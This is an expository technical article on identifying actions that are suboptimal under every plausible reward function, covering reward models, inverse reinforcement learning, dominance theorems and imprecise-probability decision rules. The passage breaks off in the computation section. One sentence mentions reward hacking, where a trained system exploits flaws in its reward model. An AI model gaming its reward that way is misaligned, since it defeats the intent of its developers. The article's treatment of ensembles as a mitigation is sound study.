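# Actions ruled out under every plausible reward function

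## Rewards, optimal actions and learned reward models

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how to choose actions that earn a high total reward over time. A reward function defines the task by assigning a number to each action in each situation. For many tasks, such as answering questions helpfully, nobody can write that function down, so developers estimate it from human feedback. People compare pairs of outputs or demonstrate the task, and an algorithm fits a reward function to their choices. Usually many reward functions fit the same feedback about equally well.

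An action may be second-best under the fitted reward function but best under the one people had in mind, so it is risky to call it suboptimal. The reward functions that remain plausible form the *reward uncertainty set*. Actions that are best under at least one of them are *possibly optimal*, and the rest are *excluded actions*. The topic has no settled name, and the relevant results come from planning with imprecise rewards, multi-objective planning, inverse reinforcement learning, reward poisoning and research on reward models.

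### Decision processes and the action gap

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) uses a version with finite sets of states and actions. Taking action $a$ in state $s$ earns a reward $r(s,a)$ and leads to a next state $s'$ with probability $P(s,a,s')$, whatever happened earlier. In the paper, the reward can also depend on the next state, and $r(s,a)$ is then its average. A reward $t$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is at least 0 and below 1. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, possibly at random, and its return is the expected discounted sum of rewards.

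Two quantities describe the best achievable behaviour. $V^*(s)$ is the highest return available from state $s$. $Q^*(s,a)$ is the return from taking $a$ now and acting optimally afterwards. They satisfy the Bellman equations:

$$Q^*(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\,V^*(s'),\qquad V^*(s)=\max_a Q^*(s,a).$$

These equations have exactly one solution. An action is optimal in $s$ if its $Q^*$ value reaches the maximum, and several actions can tie. The *action gap* is the shortfall of the others,

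$$V^*(s)-Q^*(s,a),$$

which is zero for an optimal action and positive for every other. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, use the same quantity with the sign reversed and call it the optimal advantage.

In a small example from Grand-Clément, action $a_1$ leads from a start state to a good state with probability $p$ and otherwise to a bad one, while action $a_2$ swaps the two probabilities. The good state gives a reward of 1, the bad state gives 0, and both lead back to the start. Take $p=0.75$ and $\gamma=0.9$ (illustrative values, not his). Then $V^*$ at the start is about 3.55, and playing $a_2$ once before returning to $a_1$ yields about 3.10, so the action gap is 0.45. Playing $a_2$ on every visit yields only 1.18. The gap measures the loss from taking the worse action once, so even a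 small gap can add up to a large loss for a policy that always takes that action.

### Return as a sum over visits

For a fixed policy, the return is linear in the reward. Grand-Clément derives this by moving the expectation inside the discounted sum and then collecting all the terms that belong to the same state and action. Each pair ends up with a weight

$$\mu^\pi(s,a)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\Pr(s_t=s,\,a_t=a),$$

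the discounted frequency with which policy $\pi$ visits it, and the return is

$$R(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}\mu^\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a).$$

The frequencies depend on the policy, the transitions and the starting point, but not on the reward. They add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$. Some papers, including *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026), multiply them by $1-\gamma$ so that they sum to one.

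In the example, always playing $a_1$ gives the good state a frequency of 3.55 and the bad state 1.18; the start state accounts for the remaining 5.26 of a total of 10. If the reward is $g$ in the good state, $b$ in the bad state and zero in the start state, this policy's return is $3.55g+1.18b$. The return from always playing $a_2$ is $1.18g+3.55b$, so $a_1$ is the better action whenever $g$ exceeds $b$.

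Linearity also means that a fixed policy's return under a weighted average of two rewards is the same weighted average of its returns under each. The optimal value $V^*$ is the maximum of these linear functions, one per policy, so it is piecewise linear in the reward, with a kink wherever a different policy becomes optimal.

### The one-step case

Much of this formalism is unnecessary when a language model picks a single response to a prompt, because there is no next state to plan for. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, treat the prompt as the state and the whole response as the action. They model InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human feedback, this way because the people who rank its responses look only at the current prompt. $Q^*(s,a)$ is then the reward of the response, $V^*(s)$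 is the reward of the best response, and the action gap is the difference between them.

### Rewards from comparisons

The standard way to obtain a reward for a language model is to show people two responses, $y_1$ and $y_2$, to a prompt $x$ and record which one they prefer. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, links these choices to a reward:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),$$

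where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Equal rewards give each response a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1 gives the better response about 73%, and a lead of 3 about 95%. As Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, describe the training, developers typically start from a language model already fine-tuned on demonstrations and add a layer that outputs a single number. They then adjust the parameters to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. The result is a reward model, which then stands in for human judgement while the language model trains against it.

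This leaves more than one reward function plausible, partly because the formula uses only differences between rewards. Raising the reward of every response to a prompt by the same amount therefore does not change its result; *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a short proof. This ambiguity is harmless here because the shift leaves every action gap for that prompt unchanged. A more serious reason is that the data are finite. People compare a small fraction of the possible responses, their choices are noisy, and the reward model extrapolates to the rest.

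The model itself may also be wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists its assumptions: preferences are transitive and determined by a single score for each option, only the difference in scores affects the odds, and choices are independent across pairs and do not depend on who is judging. It adds that these assumptions often fail in practice. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) objects to treating a score fitted to many people's comparisons as a neutral human preference, since the score depends partly on how the developers sampled and pooled the judgements. With many judges, there may be no single true reward to be uncertain about.

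More data would remove only some of the ambiguity. Skalse and colleagues work out what remains in multi-step tasks with unlimited data. If people compare fragments of behaviour of every length, with exactly Bradley-Terry noise, the data determine the reward of every transition that can occur. If people compare only complete runs from the start, the data can't distinguish between rewards that differ by *potential shaping*, a change that adds a bonus for entering a state and subtracts a matching amount for leaving it. Potential shaping never alters which policies are optimal.

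Comparisons are less informative without noise. When answers are noisy, we can infer how much worse an option is from how often people choose it, but from noiseless answers we can infer only the order. Suppose three runs have returns of 0, 1 and 10 under one reward function and 0, 9 and 10 under another. Both put the runs in the same order, but they can disagree about which action is better. An action that leads to the worst or the best run with equal probability has an average return of 5, which is higher than the middle run's return under the first reward function and lower under the second.

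Skalse and colleagues conclude that the ambiguity of most data sources doesn't prevent finding an optimal policy in the same environment. Noiseless comparisons are the notable exception. So with Bradley-Terry comparisons, disagreement about which action is best comes mostly from limited data and wrong modelling assumptions.

### Rewards from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning takes a policy and looks for a reward that would make it optimal. Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), characterised all such rewards. A reward makes the policy optimal exactly when, in every state, the policy's action is at least as good as each alternative, assuming the policy is followed afterwards. Because the return of a fixed policy is linear in the reward, each of these conditions is a linear inequality. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement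 Learning* (2016) restates the theorem and notes that the inequalities define a convex polytope, a region with flat sides.

Such a region can be very large. *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses a small grid as an example, with white cells worth $w_0$ each and shaded cells worth $w_1$ each. A complete demonstrated policy restricts these values only to $0\ge w_0$ and $2.539\,w_0\ge w_1$. If $w_0=-1$, for example, $w_1$ could be $-3$ or $-3{,}000$. The pair $(0,0)$ also qualifies. This problem is general, because every policy is optimal under a reward that is always zero, as *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes. A reward under which every action is optimal is called a *degenerate reward*. If the uncertainty set contains even one, no actions are excluded.

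Skalse and colleagues consider a stronger assumption, that the demonstrator takes every optimal action with positive probability. Any action the demonstrator never takes must then be suboptimal. This excludes all such actions, and it also rules out the degenerate reward unless the demonstrator takes every action in every state. The assumption is seldom justified for real demonstrators. For example, a person who always takes the same route to work may regard another route as equally good.

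### Three forms of uncertainty set

A *finite ensemble* is a list of reward functions $r_1,\dots,r_K$, usually separate reward models. Miao and colleagues cite studies by Coste and others and by Eisenstein and others in which ensembles reduced reward hacking, the tendency of a trained system to exploit flaws in its reward model. Not every list of reward models expresses uncertainty about one reward, though. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) fits a separate Bradley-Terry model to each user, so the differences between models reflect differences between people. An action excluded by such a list is best for none of those users, which may be useful to know but is different from being ruled out under uncertainty about one reward.

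A *confidence region* surrounds an estimate with everything close enough to it. Zhu and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, with true weights $\theta^*$. After $n$ comparisons, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the estimate $\hat\theta$ satisfies

$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_{\Sigma}\le C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ records how the compared responses differed in their features, so the region is narrow in directions that the comparisons covered well and wide elsewhere. Errors in the wide directions can lead to poor choices. Zhu and colleagues construct problems in which, at every sample size above one, choosing the response with the highest estimated reward loses at least 0.1 on average. A simpler region is a box, with a separate interval for each reward entry. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner,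 Krause and Ramponi, 2022) derives such intervals for rewards inferred from an expert. Apart from a logarithmic term, halving their width takes four times as many observations.

A *polytope* is the set of all rewards that satisfy a list of linear constraints, $Cr\le d$ (with $r$ written as a vector, and $d$ now a list of bounds). Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, obtain the constraints from an expert's prior bounds, from observed behaviour, or from yes-or-no questions about whether $r(s,a)$ is at least some number $b$. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, generalize this by turning each piece of feedback into the set of rewards compatible with it. A firm statement that one run is no better than another restricts the reward to one side of a plane. An exact Bradley-Terry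 probability fixes the difference between two returns, which is also a linear condition. The uncertainty set is the intersection of these sets.

Kim and colleagues apply the same construction to imperfect demonstrators. Each demonstrator has a declared limit on how far their return falls short of the optimum, and this limit becomes a linear constraint. Adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set of plausible rewards, and it strictly shrinks the set if the new demonstrator spends enough time, relative to their declared limit, on state-action pairs that no earlier demonstrator visited. A constant reward still remains in the set, because every demonstrator is optimal under it. *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning* (2024) handles this problem by selecting a reward that maximizes the separation between the expert and a poor policy. That works for training a policy,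 which needs only one reward, but it does not remove the constant reward from the set.

These forms of reward set overlap (a box is also a polytope), and none of them assigns probabilities to the rewards it contains. An action ruled out under every reward in the set is guaranteed to be ruled out under the true reward only if the set contains the true reward, and estimated sets vary a good deal in how reliably they do.

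### A gap of 0.02 and an error of 0.05

Suppose a reward model scores three responses to one prompt: A gets 0.60, B gets 0.58 and C gets 0.45. B is suboptimal, with an action gap of 0.02. Now suppose each score may be wrong by up to 0.05. A's true reward could be as low as 0.55 and B's as high as 0.63, which would make B the best response by 0.08, so B is possibly optimal. C is ruled out because its true reward is at most 0.50 and A's is at least 0.55.

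B overtakes A only because the errors in their scores can have opposite signs. If the error shifted all three scores equally, A would remain the best. Comparing A and B directly would help, but slowly. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a lead of 0.02 means that people prefer A 50.5% of the time, so it takes roughly 40,000 judgements of that pair for the lead to reach two standard errors.

Whether an action is ruled out also depends on the form of the set. An ensemble of five reward models that all score A slightly above B rules out B, but the box around the same scores does not. Even a definite answer that A is at least as good as B would not rule out B, because both could have a reward of 0.60 and ties count as optimal.

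## What it means for every plausible reward to exclude an action

Let $\mathcal A$ be the set of actions, $\mathcal R$ the reward uncertainty set and $A^*_r(s)$ the set of actions that are optimal in state $s$ under reward $r$. The excluded actions in $s$ are those that lie outside $A^*_r(s)$ for every $r$ in $\mathcal R$:

$$E_{\mathcal R}(s)=\bigcap_{r\in\mathcal R}\big(\mathcal A\setminus A^*_r(s)\big)=\mathcal A\setminus\bigcup_{r\in\mathcal R}A^*_r(s).$$

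The intersection keeps the actions that are suboptimal under every reward. The union collects the actions that are optimal under at least one reward, and removing these from the full list leaves the same excluded actions. The union is usually easier to work with, because one reward is enough to show that an action is possibly optimal, whereas excluding an action requires showing that it is suboptimal under every reward in the set.

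In *Linear Fitted-Q Iteration with Multiple Reward Functions*, Lizotte, Bowling and Murphy (2012) use the union in work on medical treatment, where patients weigh symptoms against side effects differently. They call an action dominated in a state if no such weighting makes it optimal there. To find these actions, they search for certificates of non-domination, each of which is a state and a weighting under which an action is optimal. An action can be dominated in one state but not in another. In a hypothetical example with ten actions and states described by a single number, three actions are dominated in every state, but seven are dominated in state $-4$. Lizotte and colleagues suggest using the actions that are dominated in every state to help draw up a formulary, the list of treatments generally available to a group of patients. They warn that their exclusions are estimates, since the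 values come from trial data.

Adding rewards to the uncertainty set can only shrink the set of excluded actions. If $\mathcal R\subseteq\mathcal R'$, every action that is optimal under some reward in $\mathcal R$ is also optimal under some reward in $\mathcal R'$, so $E_{\mathcal R'}(s)\subseteq E_{\mathcal R}(s)$. An uncertainty set that is too large may therefore miss some exclusions, whereas one that is too small can exclude the best action. No uncertainty set excludes every action, since each reward makes at least one action optimal.

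Multiplying a reward by a positive number leaves its optimal actions unchanged, and so does potential shaping. The uncertainty set can therefore include all such versions of its members and still rule out the same actions.

### Ties and small gaps

Because ties count as optimal, an action is excluded only if it has a positive action gap under every plausible reward. Suppose action P is worth 1 under one reward and 0 under another, Q is worth 0 and 1, and M is worth 0.5 under both. No weighted average of the two rewards makes M strictly the best, but all three actions tie at equal weights, and that tie makes M possibly optimal. Ties count because the reward with the tie might be the true one, in which case choosing M would lose no value and calling it suboptimal would be wrong.

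The definition also does not depend on the size of the loss. It excludes an action that loses 0.001 under every plausible reward, but not an action that loses 100 under all of them except one.

### A compromise between two rewards

Lizotte and colleagues illustrate their method with four actions in a final state, where each action's value is its expected reward because nothing follows. The table labels the actions A to D and the rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$. The last three columns are calculated from the paper's values and do not appear in the paper.

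| Action | Value under $r_1$ | Value under $r_2$ | Average | Worst case | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.45 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

A is the best action under $r_1$, and D is the best under $r_2$. If the uncertainty set contains just these two rewards, it excludes both B and C.

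Suppose the set also contains every mixture $(1-w)r_1+w\,r_2$, with $w$ between 0 and 1. Each action's value is then a straight line in $w$. A's line falls from 0.8 to 0.2 while B's rises from 0.5 to 0.6, and they cross at $w=3/7$, or about 0.43. B's line crosses D's at $w=0.75$. A is best below 0.43, B is best between 0.43 and 0.75, and D is best above 0.75. C's line is always 0.2 below B's, so C is never best and is the only action the set excludes.

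We can see the same thing by plotting each action as a point, with its value under $r_1$ on the horizontal axis and under $r_2$ on the vertical axis. The actions that are optimal for some mixture lie on the upper-right edge of the convex hull, the outline that a rubber band around the points would form. B is on this edge because its height is 0.6, while the straight line from A to D has a height of 0.45 directly below it. If B's value under $r_2$ were 0.4, B would lie below the line and the mixtures would exclude it too.

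Excluding B based on $r_1$ and $r_2$ alone would be a mistake. Of the four actions, B has the highest worst-case reward, the smallest maximum regret and the highest average reward, so someone who doesn't know which of the two reward functions is right has good reason to choose it.

### What a mixture represents

In the medical setting, a mixture of $r_1$ and $r_2$ is a plausible reward because it describes a real patient who cares about both symptoms and side effects. If we are instead uncertain whether $r_1$ or $r_2$ is the single true reward, one might object to including mixtures in the set of plausible rewards, since no mixture can be the true one. In that case, a mixture represents a belief about which reward is true.

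Suppose $r_1$ is right with probability $1-w$ and $r_2$ with probability $w$, and nothing that happens along the way reveals which. Write $R_r(\pi)$ for the return of policy $\pi$ under reward $r$. Since the return of a fixed policy is linear in the reward, its expected value is

$$(1-w)\,R_{r_1}(\pi)+w\,R_{r_2}(\pi)=R_{\bar r}(\pi),\qquad \bar r=(1-w)\,r_1+w\,r_2.$$

The policy with the highest expected return is therefore the optimal policy for the mixture $\bar r$, even if nobody believes that $\bar r$ is the true reward. Leaving mixtures out of the set amounts to assuming that the decision maker will be certain of one reward when it acts.

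Sometimes that assumption is correct. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (Lutz, Vos and colleagues, 2026) studies decision makers who prepare several policies in advance, learn which of a finite list of environments they face, and then pick the best one. One example is a rescue team that trains for several possible layouts of a disaster area and assesses the site before starting. Across the paper's benchmarks, moving from one prepared policy to two gave the largest reduction in worst-case regret, often bringing it close to zero. The four actions above show the same effect. A team that can prepare only one action should prepare B, with a maximum regret of 0.3, but a team that can prepare both A and D has no regret and never needs B. So excluding B on the basis of the two rewards alone is correct only if the true reward is revealed before the choice. A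 language model trained against an ensemble of reward models doesn't meet this condition, because it has to answer without learning the true reward.

Mixtures also have a practical advantage when the members of an ensemble use different scales, because rescaling the members by positive factors cannot change the excluded set. It only changes which weights correspond to which preferences. For example, if $r_2$ is multiplied by ten, D is now best at equal weights, with an average of 3.6 against 3.25 for B, and D also has the smallest maximum regret. But the mixtures still exclude only C, and B is now best for weights between about 0.07 and 0.23 instead of between 0.43 and 0.75.

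### A plan that wins under every reward

The main justification for excluding an action is a theorem about plans. A plan is any policy, possibly randomised, that the agent follows from state $s$ onwards. The theorem requires $\mathcal R$ to be convex (it contains every mixture of its members) and compact (it is bounded and includes its boundary). Boxes and bounded polytopes satisfy both conditions, and a finite ensemble does too once we add its mixtures.

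Under these conditions, an action is excluded in $s$ exactly when, for every plan that starts with it, a single other plan has a higher return under every reward in $\mathcal R$.

One direction has a short proof. Suppose every plan that starts with action $a$ has such a rival. Then for any reward $r$ in the set, even the best plan that starts with $a$ has a rival with a higher return under $r$. So $a$ is not optimal under any reward in the set, which means it is excluded.

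The other direction needs the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved for two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* gives a proof for strategies in games, and it carries over to rewards with small changes. Fix a plan $\pi$ that starts with an excluded action $a$. Imagine a game in which a planner chooses a plan $\pi'$, an adversary chooses a reward $r$ from $\mathcal R$, and the planner receives the lead of $\pi'$ over $\pi$:

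$$L(\pi',r)=R_r(\pi')-R_r(\pi).$$

1. Let the adversary choose first. The planner can reply with an optimal plan for $r$, which gives a lead of $V^*_r(s)-R_r(\pi)$. This is at least the action gap of $a$ under $r$, since $\pi$ starts with $a$ and can do no better than $Q^*_r(s,a)$.
2. The action gap is positive for every reward in the set, because $a$ is excluded. It also varies continuously with the reward, so on a compact set it has a smallest value $\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon>0$. The planner can therefore always secure a lead of at least $\varepsilon$ when choosing second.
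3. The lead is linear in the visit frequencies of $\pi'$ and linear in $r$. Both players choose from convex, compact sets. The minimax theorem then implies that the order of choosing makes no difference:

$$\max_{\pi'}\min_{r\in\mathcal R}L(\pi',r)=\min_{r\in\mathcal R}\max_{\pi'}L(\pi',r)\ge\varepsilon.$$

A single plan, chosen without knowing the reward, therefore beats $\pi$ by at least $\varepsilon$ under every reward in the set. Its guaranteed lead is at least the smallest action gap of $a$. In the four-action example, C's smallest gap is 0.2, and B beats C by 0.2 under both rewards.

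Different plans that start with $a$ may lose to different alternatives. Suppose $a$ leads to a choice between two outcomes. The first is worth 1 under $r_1$ and 0 under $r_2$, and the second is worth 0 under $r_1$ and 1 under $r_2$. Action $b$ leads to the same choice but adds 0.1 to each outcome under both rewards. Every mixture of the two rewards excludes $a$, and each plan that starts with $a$ loses to the matching plan that starts with $b$. But no single plan beats all the plans that start with $a$, since it would have to earn more than 1 under both rewards.

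Both conditions on $\mathcal R$ are necessary in general. B shows why convexity is needed, since the bare pair of rewards excludes it but no random choice among the other actions beats it under both. Compactness is needed because a set without its boundary can leave out a reward under which the action ties for best. Take three responses X, Y and Z with rewards 0, $y$ and $z$, where $y$ and $z$ range from $-1$ to 1, and call a pair $(y,z)$ plausible if $y>0$, or if $y=0$ and $z>0$. This set is convex. X is never optimal, since Y beats it when $y>0$ and Z beats it when $y=0$. However, no single choice or mix of Y and Z beats X under every plausible pair, because always choosing Y only ties with X when $y=0$, and choosing Z with any positive probability loses to X when $z=-1$ and $y$ is positive but small enough. *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*,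 by Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, shows that this can happen with sets of probabilities that are not closed, even when the set of options is convex.

### Which policies never use an excluded action

The theorem has consequences for three common ways of choosing a policy when the reward is uncertain. A Bayesian assigns probabilities to the rewards and maximizes the expected return. The other two methods don't need probabilities. *Maximin* chooses the policy with the best worst case, and *minimax regret* chooses the policy with the smallest maximum regret:

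$$\max_\pi\min_{r\in\mathcal R}R_r(\pi),\qquad \min_\pi\max_{r\in\mathcal R}\big[V^*_r-R_r(\pi)\big],$$

where $V^*_r$ is the optimal value from the start. Regan and Boutilier (2010), in *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, prefer minimax regret because maximin prepares for the worst reward in the set and so produces conservative policies. Regret counts a low return against a policy only when another policy would have done better under the same reward.

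If $\mathcal R$ is convex and compact, and the agent learns nothing about the reward as it acts, none of the three methods ever uses an excluded action. To see this, suppose a policy reaches state $s$ at step $t$ with probability $\rho>0$ and takes the excluded action $a$ there with probability $q>0$. By the theorem, some other plan beats whatever the policy does from that point on, by at least $\varepsilon$ under every reward. Switching to that plan whenever the policy was about to take $a$ raises the overall return by at least

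$$\gamma^t\rho\,q\,\varepsilon$$

under every reward. (If $\gamma=0$, only the first step matters.) The expected return and the worst case both rise by at least this amount. The maximum regret falls by at least this amount, because $V^*_r$ doesn't depend on the policy. The original policy was therefore not the best by any of the three methods. The same goes for any other criterion that prefers a policy whose return is higher by a fixed amount under every reward. In states that the policy never reaches, its choice of action has no effect and the argument doesn't apply.

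Regan and Boutilier report a related result by Xu and Mannor that some randomised combination of nondominated policies always achieves the smallest possible maximum regret. A nondominated policy is one that is optimal for at least one reward in the set, so it uses only possibly optimal actions in the states it visits.

The guarantee fails for a bare ensemble. All three methods can choose B in the four-action example, although the two rewards exclude it. If randomising is allowed, choosing B with probability 6/7 and A with probability 1/7 gives the highest worst-case expected reward, 0.543. Without B, the highest is 0.473. Choosing B with probability 5/7 and A with probability 2/7 gives the smallest maximum regret, 0.214, which rises to 0.273 without B.

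Replacing an ensemble with the set of its mixtures doesn't change what any of the methods recommends. A Bayesian's expected return is already the return under a mixture. The worst case over all mixtures occurs at a member of the ensemble, because the return is linear in the reward. Maximum regret also occurs at a member, because regret is $V^*_r$, a maximum of linear functions, minus a linear function, and is therefore convex in $r$. So to find actions that these methods can safely ignore, the search should cover all the mixtures. Checking only the ensemble's members excludes more actions, including some that the methods would select.

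### Decision makers who cannot randomise

The rival plan in the theorem may have to randomise, which is not always acceptable. Grand-Clément points out that a randomised policy can be hard to explain to practitioners, in healthcare for example, because it leaves part of the decision to a random number generator. A Bayesian never needs to randomise, since some deterministic policy is optimal for the average reward, but someone using maximin or minimax regret may need to.

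*Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) gives an example with six bets on a coin toss, where the probability of heads is between 28% and 70%. The same mathematics applies to rewards if heads and tails stand for two reward functions and the probability of heads is the weight on the first in a mixture of the two. The last two columns of the table follow from the payoffs.

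| Bet | Heads | Tails | Lowest expected gain | Highest expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 | 2.80 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.20 | 2.88 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 | 2.70 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.25 | 2.30 |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 | 2.78 |

Bet 2 is best when the probability of heads is below 40%, bet 3 between 40% and two thirds, and bet 1 above that. Bet 5 is never best, so it is excluded. Yet it has the highest guaranteed expected gain of the six, so maximin without randomising selects it. It also has the smallest maximum regret, 0.53 against 0.60 for bet 3.

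Someone who can randomise can do better than bet 5 by choosing bet 2 with probability 20% and bet 3 with probability 80%. This gives an average gain of 2.40 whether the coin lands heads or tails, 0.05 more than bet 5 in both cases. Bet 5's smallest action gap is also 0.05, and occurs when the probability of heads is 40%. But for someone who has to commit to a single bet, avoiding bet 5 lowers the guaranteed expected gain from 2.35 to 2.28. So prohibiting excluded actions can lower the worst-case expected gain if the decision maker is also not allowed to randomise. Lutz and colleagues consider only deterministic policies, mainly to keep the search finite, and acknowledge that randomised policies could do better on some problems.

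### Never-best responses in game theory

The theorem also has a game-theoretic form. A strategy is a *never-best response* if no belief about the opponent's behaviour makes it the best choice. It is *strictly dominated* if some other strategy, pure or randomised, does better against everything the opponent might do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states that a strategy is a never-best response exactly when it is strictly dominated. For rewards, the planner's strategies are plans, the opponent's strategies are reward functions, and a belief about the opponent is a mixture of rewards. In the four-action example, B is the best response to an opponent who is equally likely to play $r_1$ or $r_2$, but not to one who is certain to play $r_1$ or one who is certain to play $r_2$.

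David Pearce published the lemma in 1984, and Douglas Bernheim reached the same conclusion that year. Abraham Wald had found a closely related result, the complete class theorem, in the 1940s, when he connected statistical inference with game theory, so *Justifiability and Dominance* (Battigalli, 2026) calls the equivalence the Wald-Pearce lemma. According to *Rationalizability, Iterated Dominance, and the Theorems of Radon and Carathéodory* (2024), Pearce's proof uses the minimax theorem, while Bernheim treats strategies as points and separates them with a hyperplane. Bernheim's approach matches the picture of B on the outer edge of the convex hull, because the mixture that makes an action optimal gives the slope of a line touching the hull at that action.

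Lecture slides from Columbia University add the condition that, in games with several opponents, beliefs must be able to treat the opponents' choices as correlated. If the player has to treat them as independent, some never-best responses are not strictly dominated. This is again due to a lack of convexity, because averaging two beliefs that each treat the opponents as independent usually produces a belief that doesn't. The same problem can arise for rewards with several uncertain parts. For example, if the only beliefs considered are ones where errors in helpfulness scores are independent of errors in safety scores, the average rewards under those beliefs may not form a convex set, and the theorem may not apply.

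### Rules that exclude more or less

Philosophers and statisticians have developed several rules for choosing with a set of probabilities instead of a single one, and Troffaes compares the main rules. When applied to rewards, these rules differ in how much evidence they require before ruling out an action.

*E-admissibility*, which Isaac Levi championed, accepts an option if it maximizes expected value under at least one probability in the set. For rewards, the E-admissible actions are the possibly optimal ones, and the excluded set is everything else. Troffaes treats ties slightly differently, first removing any option if another is never worse and sometimes better. For example, an action worth 0.1 under $r_1$ and 0.7 under $r_2$ would tie with D under $r_2$ and lose to it under every other mixture. Troffaes would remove this action, but here the tie makes it possibly optimal.

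*Maximality*, which Troffaes takes from Peter Walley, rules out an action only if one particular alternative is better under every reward. Among the six bets, bet 1 has an expected gain at least 0.02 higher than bet 6 for every probability of heads in the range, so maximality rules out bet 6. It keeps bet 5 because every other bet does worse than bet 5 for some probability in the range.

*Interval dominance* requires more, because it compares one action's highest value with another's lowest, even if the two values occur under different rewards. It rules out bet 4, which can gain at most 2.30 on average, because bet 5 always gains 2.35. It keeps bet 6, whose highest expected gain of 2.78 exceeds every other bet's lowest.

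The opposite extreme is a *veto rule*, which rules out an action unless it is optimal under every plausible reward. Choosing such an action is clearly right, but often there isn't one. The veto rule removes all four actions A to D and all six bets.

| Rule | Rules out an action when | Bets it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Interval dominance | its highest value is below another action's lowest | 4 |
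| Maximality | one alternative is better under every reward | 4, 6 |
| Exclusion (not E-admissible) | no plausible reward makes it optimal | 4, 5, 6 |
| Maximin without randomising | an alternative has a better worst case | all except 5 |
| Maximax | an alternative has a better best case | all except 2 |
| Veto | some plausible reward makes it suboptimal | all six |

Troffaes proves that some of these relations hold in general. Maximality rules out every option that interval dominance rules out, and E-admissibility rules out every option that maximality rules out. Maximax, which picks the option with the best possible expected value, always picks an E-admissible option. Maximin always picks a maximal option, but bet 5 shows that its choice need not be E-admissible. The veto rule removes every action that exclusion removes, since an action that is suboptimal under every reward is suboptimal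 under some reward.

The rules also respond differently to new information. Troffaes observes that as the set of probabilities shrinks, interval dominance, maximality and E-admissibility leave the same number of options or fewer. Maximin and maximax usually select one option however little is known, so they don't indicate how much the evidence has settled. The veto rule responds in the wrong direction, because greater ignorance adds plausible rewards, which can make it rule out more actions but never fewer.

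The case for exclusion over maximality depends on the decision maker being able to randomise. Troffaes argues that bet 5 should perhaps not count as optimal because a random choice between bets 2 and 3 is better. He also shows that no such random choice can beat an E-admissible option. If the decision maker can choose among all randomised options, maximality and E-admissibility agree. If the decision maker cannot randomise, maximality is reasonable and gives the right answer about bet 5.

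Maximality has another advantage when someone has only a finite ensemble. If one action beats another under every member, it also beats it under every mixture in a one-step problem, because the difference between their values is linear in the weights. Troffaes, in *Finite Approximations To Coherent Choice*, makes the corresponding point for probabilities, that pairwise comparisons depend only on the extreme points of the set's closed convex hull. Applied to $r_1$ and $r_2$ alone, maximality rules out C and keeps B, as the mixtures do. It can miss exclusions that depend on randomising, but it cannot wrongly rule out a compromise like B.

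Interval dominance, maximality and exclusion rule out the same actions in a one-step problem where each action's reward varies independently within its own interval, because an action is then possibly optimal exactly when its highest reward is at least as great as every other action's lowest. The three rules can differ when errors are shared. For example, if the only possible error shifts the earlier scores of 0.60 and 0.58 equally, by up to 0.05, the intervals overlap and interval dominance keeps both responses, but maximality and exclusion rule out the one that always scores lower.

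## Computing the excluded actions

To exclude an action, an algorithm must show that the action gap is positive under every reward in the uncertainty set. It can check a finite ensemble one reward at a time, but boxes, polytopes and sets of mixtures contain infinitely many rewards, so the available methods depend on the shape of the set. Some are exact. The rest make either *false exclusions*, which remove actions that are possibly optimal, or *missed exclusions*, which keep actions that no plausible reward makes optimal.

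### A finite ensemble

With $K$ reward functions, we solve $K$ decision processes, one per reward, and list the optimal actions in each state. The excluded actions are those that appear on none of the $K$ lists. Linear programming solves each process in polynomial time, although policy iteration is more common in practice. Policy iteration starts with any policy $\pi$, computes its value $V^\pi$ from a system of linear equations, and then calculates what each action would gain if the agent took it once and followed $\pi$ afterwards:

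$$\Delta^\pi(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')V^\pi(s')-V^\pi(s).$$

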